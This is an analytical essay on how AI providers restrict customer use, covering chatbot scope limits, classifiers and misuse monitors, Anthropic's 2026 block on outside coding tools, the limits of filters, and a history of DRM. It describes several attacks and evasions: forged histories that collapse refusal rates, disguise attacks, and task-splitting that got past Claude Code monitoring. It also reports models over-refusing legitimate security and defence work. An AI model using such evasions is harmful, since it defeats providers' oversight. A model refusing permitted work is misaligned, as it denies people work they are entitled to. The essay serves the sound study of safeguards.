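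Liu and colleagues invented 30 companies with a total of 882 rules and put 900 such mixed questions to nine models. The models mishandled 33.1% of the questions on average, with error rates from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the researchers tested the same rules one at a time on five of the models, error rates were only 2.4% to 4.2%. The researchers chose difficult questions and also counted withholding something the model should have provided as an error, so the higher figures don't show how often chatbots exceed their scope in daily use. The results do suggest that tests with clearly off-topic questions overstate how well scope limits work.

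Agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, seem even harder to keep within bounds. In *ScopeBench* (2026), agents kept to a stated boundary in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, depending on the model, and the rate did not simply follow from their skill at the tasks.

### Company chatbots that left their task

The Information reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that someone had got the chatbot on clothing company Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra, the startup whose software ran the chatbot, blamed a "bad actor" and apologised to Gap. A reporter then tried the chatbots of two software companies. Glean's chatbot recommended two to three bottles of vodka for a party of about 20 people, and gave medical and legal advice in case a guest was injured. The reporter's questions to it were ordinary, so even a casual user could have taken it off its task.

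Chipotle responded to the coding requests by making its chatbot block irrelevant conversations, as CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported on March 24. Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was still going off topic then. Ian Jacobs, an analyst at Opus Research, told CX Foundation that companies should enforce scope "at the product level, not just in the prompt".

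### Secrecy, topic checks and stored history

Some operators also tell the model to keep its instructions secret. Keeping instructions secret is a different aim from following them, and Wallace and colleagues tested the two separately. A passenger who learns that an airline's chatbot is told to discuss only travel still cannot delete that instruction. A model can also be much better at one than the other. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, Grok 4.20 kept to permitted topics and opinions 98.9% of the time, but obeyed restrictions on disclosing information only 68.5% of the time. Secrecy has some value because knowing the prompt can help someone plan an attack, but operators should assume that users will read the prompt, and keep passwords and customer data out of it.

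To enforce scope outside the prompt, an operator can put a topic classifier in front of the main model. The classifier labels each question "travel" or "other", and ordinary code rejects the second kind before the main model runs. (Providers' misuse classifiers can sit in the same place, but look for harm instead of irrelevance.)

Suppose the classifier stops 90% of disguised questions and the main model refuses 95% of the rest, roughly as Claude Opus 4.1 did. If their errors were independent, only 0.5% of disguised questions would get an answer. The real share is probably higher, because a good disguise may well fool both. The classifier will also reject some proper questions. An error rate of 2% would turn away 200 of every 10,000 passengers. It also handles mixed questions badly, because it must pass or reject the whole message. David C warns against the cruder method of blocking known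 phrases, since attackers can keep rewording a request.

Storing the conversation on the server also prevents callers from inventing a history in which the model has already answered an off-topic question. Lei and colleagues tested a human-resources assistant after one such lapse. Llama-3.3 refused 3% of disguised questions, down from 69%, and Mistral's 24B model refused 29%, down from 93%. A caller who cannot edit the history has to cause a real lapse first. If the operator's software detects the lapse, it can remove that exchange from the history or start a new conversation.

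This protects the airline from its passengers but does little to protect the provider from the airline, because the airline normally assembles the conversation history itself. To place the same kind of limit on its own customers, a provider has to store their conversations or reject altered ones. Anthropic, for example, now rejects conversations with edits around its newest models' hidden reasoning.

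## Access only through the provider's own software

A provider that does not want customers to write the prompts can write the whole scaffold itself. Customers then reach the model only through the provider's own agent or app. In the airline's case, the provider would sell a finished baggage assistant without direct access to the model. How much the scaffold restrains the airline depends mostly on whose computer it runs on.

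### On the server or on the user's machine

If the scaffold runs on the provider's server, the customer sends only a task and gets back a finished answer. The customer cannot skip a check or change the order of the steps, because the server doesn't accept requests to do either.

Many coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are programs that people usually run on their own computers. Claude Code sends the user's task to the model, which replies with a tool call, for example to open a file or run a test. The program carries out the call on the user's computer, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model has finished. A task with 40 tool calls, made one at a time, reaches Anthropic as 41 separate requests.

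The sender names its own software in a few labels on each request, but nothing in the request proves that Claude Code wrote the prompt or that the test ran. The computer's owner can alter or replace the program. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware or an operating system about which software is running, is one attempt to provide such proof.

| | Scaffold on the provider's server | Scaffold on the user's machine |
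|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The provider's code writes them | The machine's owner can rewrite them |
| Tools | Only those the provider connects | Anything the machine can run |
| Order of steps | The provider's code sets it | The machine's owner can change it |
| What the provider sees | Every step | The messages that arrive |

The same scaffold can run on the user's machine or on the provider's servers. OpenAI made the command-line version of Codex, its coding agent, open source in April 2025, so anyone could read, change and run it. A month later the company launched a cloud version that gave each task its own sandbox. With the Agents API of September 2026, OpenAI sells the scaffold behind Codex as a hosted service, according to *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 字母榜.

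Anthropic has moved in the other direction with Managed Agents, which began as a scaffold on managed infrastructure. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta that lets customers run the agents in their own cloud or on their own premises. A bank with confidential records has good reason to want this, but Anthropic then no longer controls the machine the agent runs on.

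### Anthropic's block on outside coding tools

The best-documented attempt to tie access to an official client involved Claude Code. Anthropic sells Claude mainly through flat-price monthly subscriptions, which cover its own apps, including Claude Code, and through an API that charges for each token. When a subscriber logs in, Claude Code receives an OAuth credential that lets it act for that account. By late 2025, several rival coding agents, including OpenCode, Cline and RooCode, were using these credentials too. Anthropic's servers treated their requests as coming from Claude Code, according to AI Central's *Escape Velocity*.

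At about 02:20 UTC on January 9, 2026, Anthropic's servers began to reject requests from third-party tools using Claude Code credentials. The blog post *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* says Anthropic gave no notice and users saw only an error message saying the credential was for Claude Code. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, then confirmed on X that Anthropic had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness", as VentureBeat reported. The abuse filters had also banned some customers' accounts by mistake, and Anthropic lifted the bans it knew of.

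Shihipar gave technical reasons. The outside tools produced unusual traffic and did not send telemetry, the data a program reports to its maker about how it is running. Without telemetry, Anthropic had trouble finding bugs, managing rate limits and helping customers, according to PiunikaWeb's (2026) summary of the complaint. Users also tended to blame Claude when an outside tool failed.

Many customers thought the real reason was cost. Commenters on the forum Hacker News compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet, and one said it was easy to use more than $1,000 of tokens a month at API prices. Zed (2026), which makes a code editor, later estimated that subscriptions had subsidised agent use by 15 to 30 times. At that rate, a heavy user on a $200 plan could get $3,000 to $6,000 worth of use.

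One subscriber asked why the client mattered, since the plan had the same usage limits in every client. It probably matters because a flat price works only if most people stop well short of their limits, and an agent can keep coding all night while its user sleeps. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, made a similar point in April, saying that Anthropic had not built its subscriptions for the way outside tools used them. He also said that these tools often bypassed Anthropic's prompt cache, which saves computing power by reusing earlier work.

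Within days, OpenCode launched a $200 monthly plan that reportedly used a business API connection, and worked with OpenAI to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenCode instead. Some Claude subscribers cancelled their plans.

Anthropic then changed its rules several times. In mid-February it added the restriction to its terms, and in early April it announced a general ban on using subscriptions to run outside agents, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run around the clock. By one estimate, 135,000 copies were running at the time. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) explained that subscribers could still use Claude in such tools if they paid through the API or bought "extra usage" on top of their plan.

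In May Anthropic offered a compromise. From June 15, outside tools would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, with tokens charged at full API prices. Critics on X called this "gaslighting", according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). On June 15, Anthropic announced the change and withdrew it about two hours later. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that "for now" third-party apps, and agents built with the company's own toolkit, still draw on ordinary subscription limits.

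The pause did not restore the earlier terms for every outside tool. In July, a blogger who logged in to Claude through Pi, another coding agent, saw a warning that Anthropic would bill this use per token, according to Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026).

As of November 2026, Anthropic's terms reserve subscription logins for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps. Outside developers have to use API keys, and may not offer a Claude login in their products or send requests through their users' plans. A company may include Claude Code in its product as long as it doesn't modify the program and each user has their own account and pays for their own use. Since October 7, the larger plans have included some monthly API credit.

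### Price, client and purpose

These rules did little to limit what people used Claude for. The ordinary paid API stayed open, so a customer whom Anthropic blocked on January 9 could do the same work that afternoon, with the same model in the same tool, at a higher price. Anthropic regulates purposes separately through its *Usage Policy* (2026), which applies equally to people who use its apps, developers who use its API and customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider.

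In the same week as the block, Anthropic also cut off developers at xAI, a rival AI company, from using Claude in Cursor, an independent code editor. Sources told VentureBeat that this was a separate decision. Unlike the block, it concerned purpose, because Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. But it depended on who the customer was, since Cursor itself could still offer Claude.

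The later events fit the cost explanation best. In April and May, Anthropic was willing to let the outside tools back in if their users paid by the token. Charging by the token covers the cost of heavy use but doesn't supply the missing telemetry. The technical complaints may well have been true, but Anthropic was evidently prepared to accept those problems if users paid for their usage.

Critics also accused Anthropic of lock-in, or making it expensive to leave its own software. If a Claude subscription is much cheaper per token than the API but works only in Claude Code, a rival agent has to be good enough to justify paying many times more for the same model. Invidious Musings preferred OpenCode's interface and argued that the restriction let Anthropic fall behind better tools. Toolmakers also depend on decisions they cannot predict. In June 2025, the code editor Windsurf said that Anthropic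 had cut off nearly all of its direct access to some Claude models with less than a week's notice.

Anthropic responded that computing capacity is limited and that it puts customers of its own products and its API first. Other businesses commonly offer discounts only as part of a bundle, and the critics who make rival editors have their own commercial interest. The objection still matters for safety, because a provider that cited misuse as its reason for closing its API to everything but its own client would gain the same commercial advantage. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether preventing misuse or gaining that advantage had mattered more to the provider.

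The block also shows how such a rule affects honest customers. Within hours, a developer posted a patch he expected to work "for a while". In September, nurguteszeug's *T3 Code* (2026) said that ways around the rule still existed, but that saving some money on a few agent runs wasn't worth the risk of losing the account. The writer instead chose an app that puts a new interface on the official Claude Code. The risk of losing the account deterred this customer, but it would matter much less to someone with dozens of accounts.

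### How Google and OpenAI treated outside agents

Google had a similar policy to Anthropic's and at first enforced it more harshly. In February 2026 it cut off users who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's coding platform, some of whom were paying $250 a month. VentureBeat reported that Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind blamed a surge in "malicious usage" that had slowed the service for everyone else, but accepted that some of those cut off had not known they were breaking the terms.

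Google told VentureBeat that it had blocked access only to Antigravity. In *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer posted a support reply saying that the suspension also covered Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. On February 27 Google restored the accounts but kept the rule, according to a post that the blogger DeepakNess reproduced.

OpenAI took the opportunity to support the use of ChatGPT subscriptions in other companies' software. In March, soon after it hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, Romain Huet of OpenAI wrote that people should be able to use their subscription "wherever they like", naming OpenCode, Pi and even Claude Code. Willison's *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API* (2026) called this "an easy karma win". In May Zed added a ChatGPT login to its editor in cooperation with OpenAI. But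 in August the head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, said that services which share or resell subscriptions would trigger the company's risk controls, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026).

OpenAI has also given a safety reason for keeping a model inside its own products. When it launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it offered the model in ChatGPT and Codex but not yet through the API because, it said, "API deployments require different safeguards". On the same day, Simon Willison, a software developer, used GPT-5.5 from his own command-line program through his Codex subscription, a kind of access that OpenAI staff had publicly endorsed. OpenAI therefore limited which accounts could use the model and could still apply checks on its servers, but customers did not need to use its client.

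### How much the scaffold adds to the model

If a scaffold contributes much of a model's capability, a provider that keeps a good scaffold to itself also withholds some of that capability. The public evidence in this dispute comes from individual users. In July 2026 a developer known as Theo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did better on some tasks inside Claude Code than inside Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for its models (冬梅, 2026, *AI圈上演神级互撕！Codex、Claude Code两位负责人公开对喷*). One developer's impression isn't enough to establish the size of the effect, but it suggests that a provider's own scaffold is not always the best one for its model.

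Settings that a scaffold would normally choose can also affect how well a model performs. Willison asked GPT-5.5 to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At the default effort setting, the model used 39 tokens of hidden reasoning and drew a mangled bicycle. At a much higher setting, it used 9,322 tokens, about 240 times as many. That took almost four minutes, and he thought the picture was much better.

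A scaffold can also improve results by having the model try repeatedly. Around the end of 2025, a plugin for Claude Code became popular because it fed each failure back to the model until the code passed its tests. Suppose a model solves a problem on 10% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. In practice, an error message may help the model on its next attempt, or the model may repeat the same mistake. The method needs a way to test for success, so it suits software better than work such as legal advice.

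Limiting the length of a run can reduce what a model achieves. But if the scaffold stops after three attempts, the user can start the task again, so the provider has to count attempts across the whole account.

Keeping the scaffold secret is a weak control while the API remains open. OpenAI publishes the scaffold behind Codex, and outsiders have written good scaffolds themselves. Some developers run Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, according to The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models*. As with a narrow endpoint, the limit would hold only if the provider also closed the general API.

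### What a fixed scaffold can limit

A scaffold on the provider's server can firmly limit what the model does during a task. If the baggage assistant's only tool looks up the airline's rules, no prompt can make it send an email or book a flight. The provider can also restrict which websites the agent can reach, which passwords it has and how long it runs, and can require a person's approval before certain steps. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so they don't depend on whether the model follows instructions.

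Commercial products often leave many of these choices to the customer. Codex Cloud runs tasks on computers that OpenAI manages, but customers configure network access and credentials. These settings mainly protect customers from the agent's mistakes. To restrict what customers do, the provider would have to set limits that customers could not raise.

If the scaffold runs on the user's machine, the provider can enforce only the limits that its server applies to every request, such as a token allowance. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes limits that reset every five hours and every week, with a separate weekly limit for Fable on the larger plans. These limits cap the amount of use, regardless of which program sends the requests.

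Neither kind of scaffold determines what users ask for. A coding agent has to accept instructions in free text, because programmers' problems are too varied to list in advance, and it will often answer questions about other subjects too. Other software can also send the instructions. Claude Code has an official mode that takes a single instruction, prints the result and exits, so a script can call it every morning to write a report. A program that can call the official client this way can do much of what it could do with a general API.

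The provider also loses control of the answer once it leaves its software. Codex Cloud may write a program in a sandbox with no internet access, but the customer can copy the program to another computer and run it. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. An operator of such a network could request each article in an official app and paste it into the site by hand. Removing the agent's web browser would slow the operator down a little but would not prevent publication.

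## Why a request does not show what it is for

Official apps and fixed scaffolds still let people type what they like, so a provider that wants to control purposes has to work them out from what people send. A short argument suggests that it cannot do this reliably one request at a time:

1. The same text can serve a permitted purpose or a forbidden one.
2. Which purpose it serves depends on facts outside the request.
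3. People can divide a large task into parts that each look ordinary.
4. So no rule that judges single requests can separate all permitted uses from all forbidden ones.

### Emails and security fixes

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, use phishing to show how the same text can serve honest or harmful purposes. In phishing, a criminal emails people to trick them into opening something harmful. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, and honest colleagues send emails like that every week. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives. They conclude that a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails, including honest marketing.

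Security work has the same difficulty. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. A developer needs the results to fix the code, but an intruder who has copied it could use the same results to break in. Even the fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the new version with the old one.

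Some content is harmful whatever its purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor give child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text as examples. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. A developer can still block all nude images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. Blocking all emails would be absurd because it would prevent much more honest use.

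Security requests fall between these cases. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues distinguished between explaining a flaw, demonstrating that it exists and building a working attack. They counted explanations as safe and attacks as risky, although companies also hire testers to write attacks. Three experts scored the demonstrations by how much work each would leave for an attacker. Compared in pairs, the experts' scores fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky 18% of the time.

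### What the request leaves out

The purpose of an email can depend on what is in the attachment, and the purpose of a code scan can depend on who owns the code. Job applications are another example. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, describe a case in which people used language models to help get remote jobs under false identities. An honest applicant might ask for the same cover letter, since only the name at the top of the fraudulent one would be false.

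Users can state their purpose, but they can also lie about it. Models have also responded badly to honest statements. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused or evaded 12.2% of them. The rate was 21.8% when the student mentioned being authorised, and 11.6% otherwise. Removing the mention from the refused prompts lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, though some of that fall may be due to chance, since a refused prompt sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks.

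Linder and colleagues also found that three leading models refused a request that opened with a malicious statement, then complied when a different opening introduced the same actions. They recommend ignoring stated intent and judging the technical content: how much of an attack the reply would carry out, how much harm the attack could do, how much expertise it takes, how much the reply would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for such things. This would make refusals more consistent, and it would also give the developer and the intruder the same answer to the same request.

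### Dividing a task

Someone planning a surprise party can order a cake from one shop, book a room from another business and ask a friend to keep Saturday free without telling any of them about the party. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can do harmful work by combining models that are each safe on their own. Even a perfectly aligned model could contribute to that work without producing a malicious output.

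*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code against thirty targets around the world. They had divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive work. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

To divide a task, however, the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For example, a model will supply any letter of the alphabet, but this doesn't help a user obtain a forbidden text, because they would already have to know the text to put the letters in order.

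Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the same persuasive email and five of them are criminals. A rule based only on the text cannot distinguish the criminals from the others. Allowing the request helps five criminals, while refusing it turns away 995 honest people. Refusing half of the requests at random would stop two or three criminals and turn away about 500 honest people. But if 900 of the 1,000 people who send some other text are criminals, refusing it is sensible. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, and their number depends on who sends each kind of text.

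### Limits on any filter

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, looked for limits that better classifiers could not remove. They define censorship as a function. Let *P* be the set of texts that the provider permits. The filter passes a permitted text *x* unchanged and replaces any other with a permitted text *x′*, such as an apology:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \in P \\ x' & \text{otherwise, with } x' \in P \end{cases}$$

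A syntactic filter matches patterns, such as words on a list. A semantic filter is based on meaning, such as a provider's ban on instructions for tax fraud, however they are worded.

Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, limits semantic filtering when the text is a computer program. For any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as being harmless, no procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has that property. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not strictly apply to real computers, but they point out that antivirus software faces much the same problem in practice.

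The next result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can encode its answer in any reversible way the user describes, and that the filter has access only to the answer, with no information about which encodings the user can reverse. Any answer could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter would have to permit everything or nothing.

These are strong assumptions, and the researchers note that the result does not apply to a filter that also reads the request. Disguise can also make the model less capable. In tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026), Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that used disguise.

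Tasks split into parts are harder to stop, because a filter could judge every text correctly and still let the whole task through. Glukhov and colleagues see a possible exception where the provider has approved every input and output in advance, as with a menu or an endpoint that returns only labels. The provider could then check every combination, though there might be an enormous number of them.

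Later theoretical work extends these limits. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filtering prompts and filtering outputs both face computational barriers. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up by Glukhov and others, proves that limiting how much forbidden information can leak through a model's answers always makes the model less useful.

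Glukhov and colleagues conclude that censorship is a computer security problem, which better machine learning alone will not solve. They recommend methods security engineers use for problems with no complete solution, such as deciding which users and sources to trust, limiting what others can access, and monitoring use. Narayanan and Kapoor also want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. For phishing, they prefer email scanners and lists of harmful web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. A reply to them, *ai safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful.

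The theorems are about perfect filters. They don't show how often an imperfect one fails, or how many honest users it turns away.

### How well classifiers work

The best published results are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where much of the harm is visible in the content. Anthropic's first classifiers for these weapons, described in 2025, checked the prompt and the answer separately. They refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased the computation required by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a system that reads each answer together with its prompt.

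The new system works in two stages. First, a probe checks everything as the model writes, using a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores to determine whether to refuse. Anthropic ran it in the background on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, and it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic.

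Anthropic also paid people to attack successive versions. It counted a high-risk failure when a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Version | High-risk failures | Attempts | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, prompt and answer separate | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Prompt and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
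| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is less certain. At the older design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about four failures. If attempts were independent, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing one or none. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the final version.

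The overall refusal rate may understate how often biology and chemistry requests are refused, because most traffic has nothing to do with weapons. If one request in 100 concerned biology or chemistry and all the refusals fell there, 5% of those requests would be refused. That is still far less than refusing all bioengineering requests, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought a model would have to do to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. Anthropic's system can refuse much less because it accepts a small risk of failure.

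Models do worse at separating safe from risky security work. Saebo and colleagues tested ten models on 430 tasks. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models rarely refused anything, and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check.

Refusing safe requests can do harm too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Saebo and colleagues, leading models refused when Hugging Face asked them for help with its defence, and the company switched to open-weight models.

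### When misuse is rare

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare enough. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are misuse, and its monitor catches 99% of misuse but wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless requests. The monitor would flag 99 cases of misuse and about 50,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 500 would be correct.

In general, if a share *π* of requests is misuse, and the monitor catches a share *s* of misuse and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of flags that are right is

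$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When *π* is one in 100,000, the monitor's false flags far outnumber its true ones. On a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, more than 99% of the same monitor's flags would be right. For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) reports how much misuse a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false flags. Neither the catch rate nor the false-flag rate depends on how common misuse is in the test.

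A second review can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor checks everything the first one flagged, and it confirms 95% of the real misuse and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests.

| | Misuse | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 99 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| Confirmed by the second | 94 | about 500 | 16% |

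If a person then spent ten minutes on each remaining case, the work would take about 100 hours, compared with more than 8,000 without the second monitor. Adding the second monitor also results in five more missed cases, because it can only reject flags and never receives the cases the first one missed.

The hypothetical 1% is close to Anthropic's actual rate. Its second stage received 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so it let through about 99% of the requests the probe had flagged. But 0.05% of 10 million requests is 5,000 refusals. If only 100 requests were misuse, at least 98% of those refusals would be mistakes. An unnecessary refusal may waste a minute of a user's time, while closing the account could stop a business, so a provider can reasonably refuse a request on much weaker evidence than it needs for a ban.

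### Reading conversations and accounts

Narayanan and Kapoor expected that reviewing an account afterwards would be far easier than judging each query, because an account may contain hundreds of queries and investigators may also know of an actual attack. In 2024 they complained that developers had published too little to show how well such reviews worked.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, who sends nothing but misuse, and that the provider uses the same first monitor. Each flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to a misuser by 0.99/0.005, or 198. If an account sends three requests, the chance that it belongs to a misuser is 0.2% after the first is flagged, 28% after the first two are flagged, and nearly 99% after all three are flagged. This assumes that the monitor's mistakes are independent, which is not true for an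 honest security researcher, whose work may set off the monitor every day.

Tests show a smaller gain from judging a user's prompts together. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model judge them as a group. They measured AUC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one; guessing would score 0.5. For Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 on single prompts to 0.86 on users' histories. For a smaller model they had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False flags increased sharply when harmful users also sent many ordinary requests.

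Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on simulated agent transcripts. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on divided tasks. They were much worse at flagging the misuse at the right time, after the agent's first harmful step but before it completed the harmful goal. After a late flag, a provider can still close the account, but it cannot recover stolen data.

A provider can also compare requests from different accounts. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built in 2026 gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group looks suspicious enough, a language model reads the related requests together. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

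The researchers hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.47% of the harmless conversations, a rate that would produce 147,000 false flags in a service with 10 million harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught 55% of the attacks at the same rate of false flags. Their monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers write that their method "does not solve" the problem.

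Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a provider cannot tell from requests alone who combines the answers if it cannot link the accounts involved. The provider therefore also needs evidence of identity, such as the safety identifiers that apps send for their users, or some control over how people use the answers.

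## What the history of copy protection shows

Film studios, record labels and game publishers have tried for decades to control what buyers do with their products. Their main method is digital rights management (DRM), technical measures that limit how films, music, games or software can be used. DRM has a long public record, whereas AI companies have sold access through APIs for only a few years and publish little about how their controls fail.

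### Why the buyer ends up with the key

Encryption usually protects a message from outsiders, who can't read it without the key that the sender and recipient share. With a DVD, the recipient is also the person the studio wants to stop from copying the film. The buyer's player has to decrypt the film to show it, so the buyer's home must contain both the encrypted film and a working key. The studio can hide the key in a chip or in deliberately confusing code, but it can't leave the key out. Even a player that hides its key perfectly has to show the picture on a screen, where a camera can record it.

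### DVD and Blu-ray

The Content Scramble System (CSS), introduced around 1996, was the first widely used copy protection system for DVDs. Each disc carried 409 copies of its disc key, each encrypted with a different player key. A licensed player decrypted one copy, then used the disc key to get the keys that unscrambled the film. If one player's key leaked, studios could leave the matching copy off future discs.

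CSS, the encryption on DVDs, used keys only 40 bits long, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities. US rules at the time prohibited the export of stronger encryption. In 1999 a small group that included a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, took apart a licensed software player and released DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. That November Frank Stevenson published an analysis of the cipher that let an ordinary computer recover a disc key in less than 18 seconds. People could also work out every valid player key, so the studios could no longer fix the problem by leaving one compromised key off new discs. They couldn't switch to a better cipher either, because the players already in people's homes could not have read the new discs.

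The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which protects Blu-ray and HD DVD, fixed both weaknesses. It uses a well-studied public cipher with 128-bit keys, which gives about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> times as many possible keys as CSS. It also arranges the players' keys in a tree, so the licensing body can shut out one compromised player without replacing the keys in the others. New discs then carry key material that the excluded player can't use.

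But the player still had to hold a key. In late 2006 and early 2007, people found keys in the memory of computers running licensed player programs, without having to break the cipher. Copied HD DVD films appeared on file-sharing networks in January 2007, and by mid-February someone had found a key that worked for every disc released so far. In April the licensing body revoked the keys of two popular player programs, so honest owners had to install an update before they could watch new films.

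The revocations started a race:

| Version of the key material | First discs | First known circumvention | Time it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 13, 2007 | 10 months |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | Failed 5 days before release |
| 7 | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | Less than a day |
| 9 | About September 3, 2008 | March 20, 2009 | 6½ months |
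| 12 | October 9, 2008 | April 6, 2009 | 6 months |

These dates are not strictly comparable, because some mark the publication of a key and others the release of a commercial program that could copy the discs. Still, they suggest that revocation sometimes delayed copying by half a year and sometimes not at all. It also applied only to future discs. The licensing body could not change a disc that someone already owned, or recall a copy made from it.

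### The darknet argument

In 2002, before AACS existed, *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, by Biddle, England and colleagues, explained why better copy protection might make little difference. All four worked at Microsoft but were giving their own opinions. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing programs to schoolchildren swapping discs.

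The argument assumes that some fraction of users will be able to copy any widely distributed work, that people will copy works that interest them if they can, and that fast connections link these people to one another. If all three hold, the protection has to stop every buyer, because one buyer who makes a copy is enough to supply the darknet.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. If *N* people buy a film, and each independently has a chance *p* of making an unprotected copy and sharing it, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

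$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each of a million buyers has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking a film, a leak is almost certain (99.995%). Making the protection ten times as strong lowers the chance of a leak to 63%, and making it a hundred times as strong lowers it to about 10%. If the film then sells ten million copies instead of one million, the chance rises back to 63%. Real buyers aren't independent, since one person's copying program helps the next, which makes things worse for the studio.

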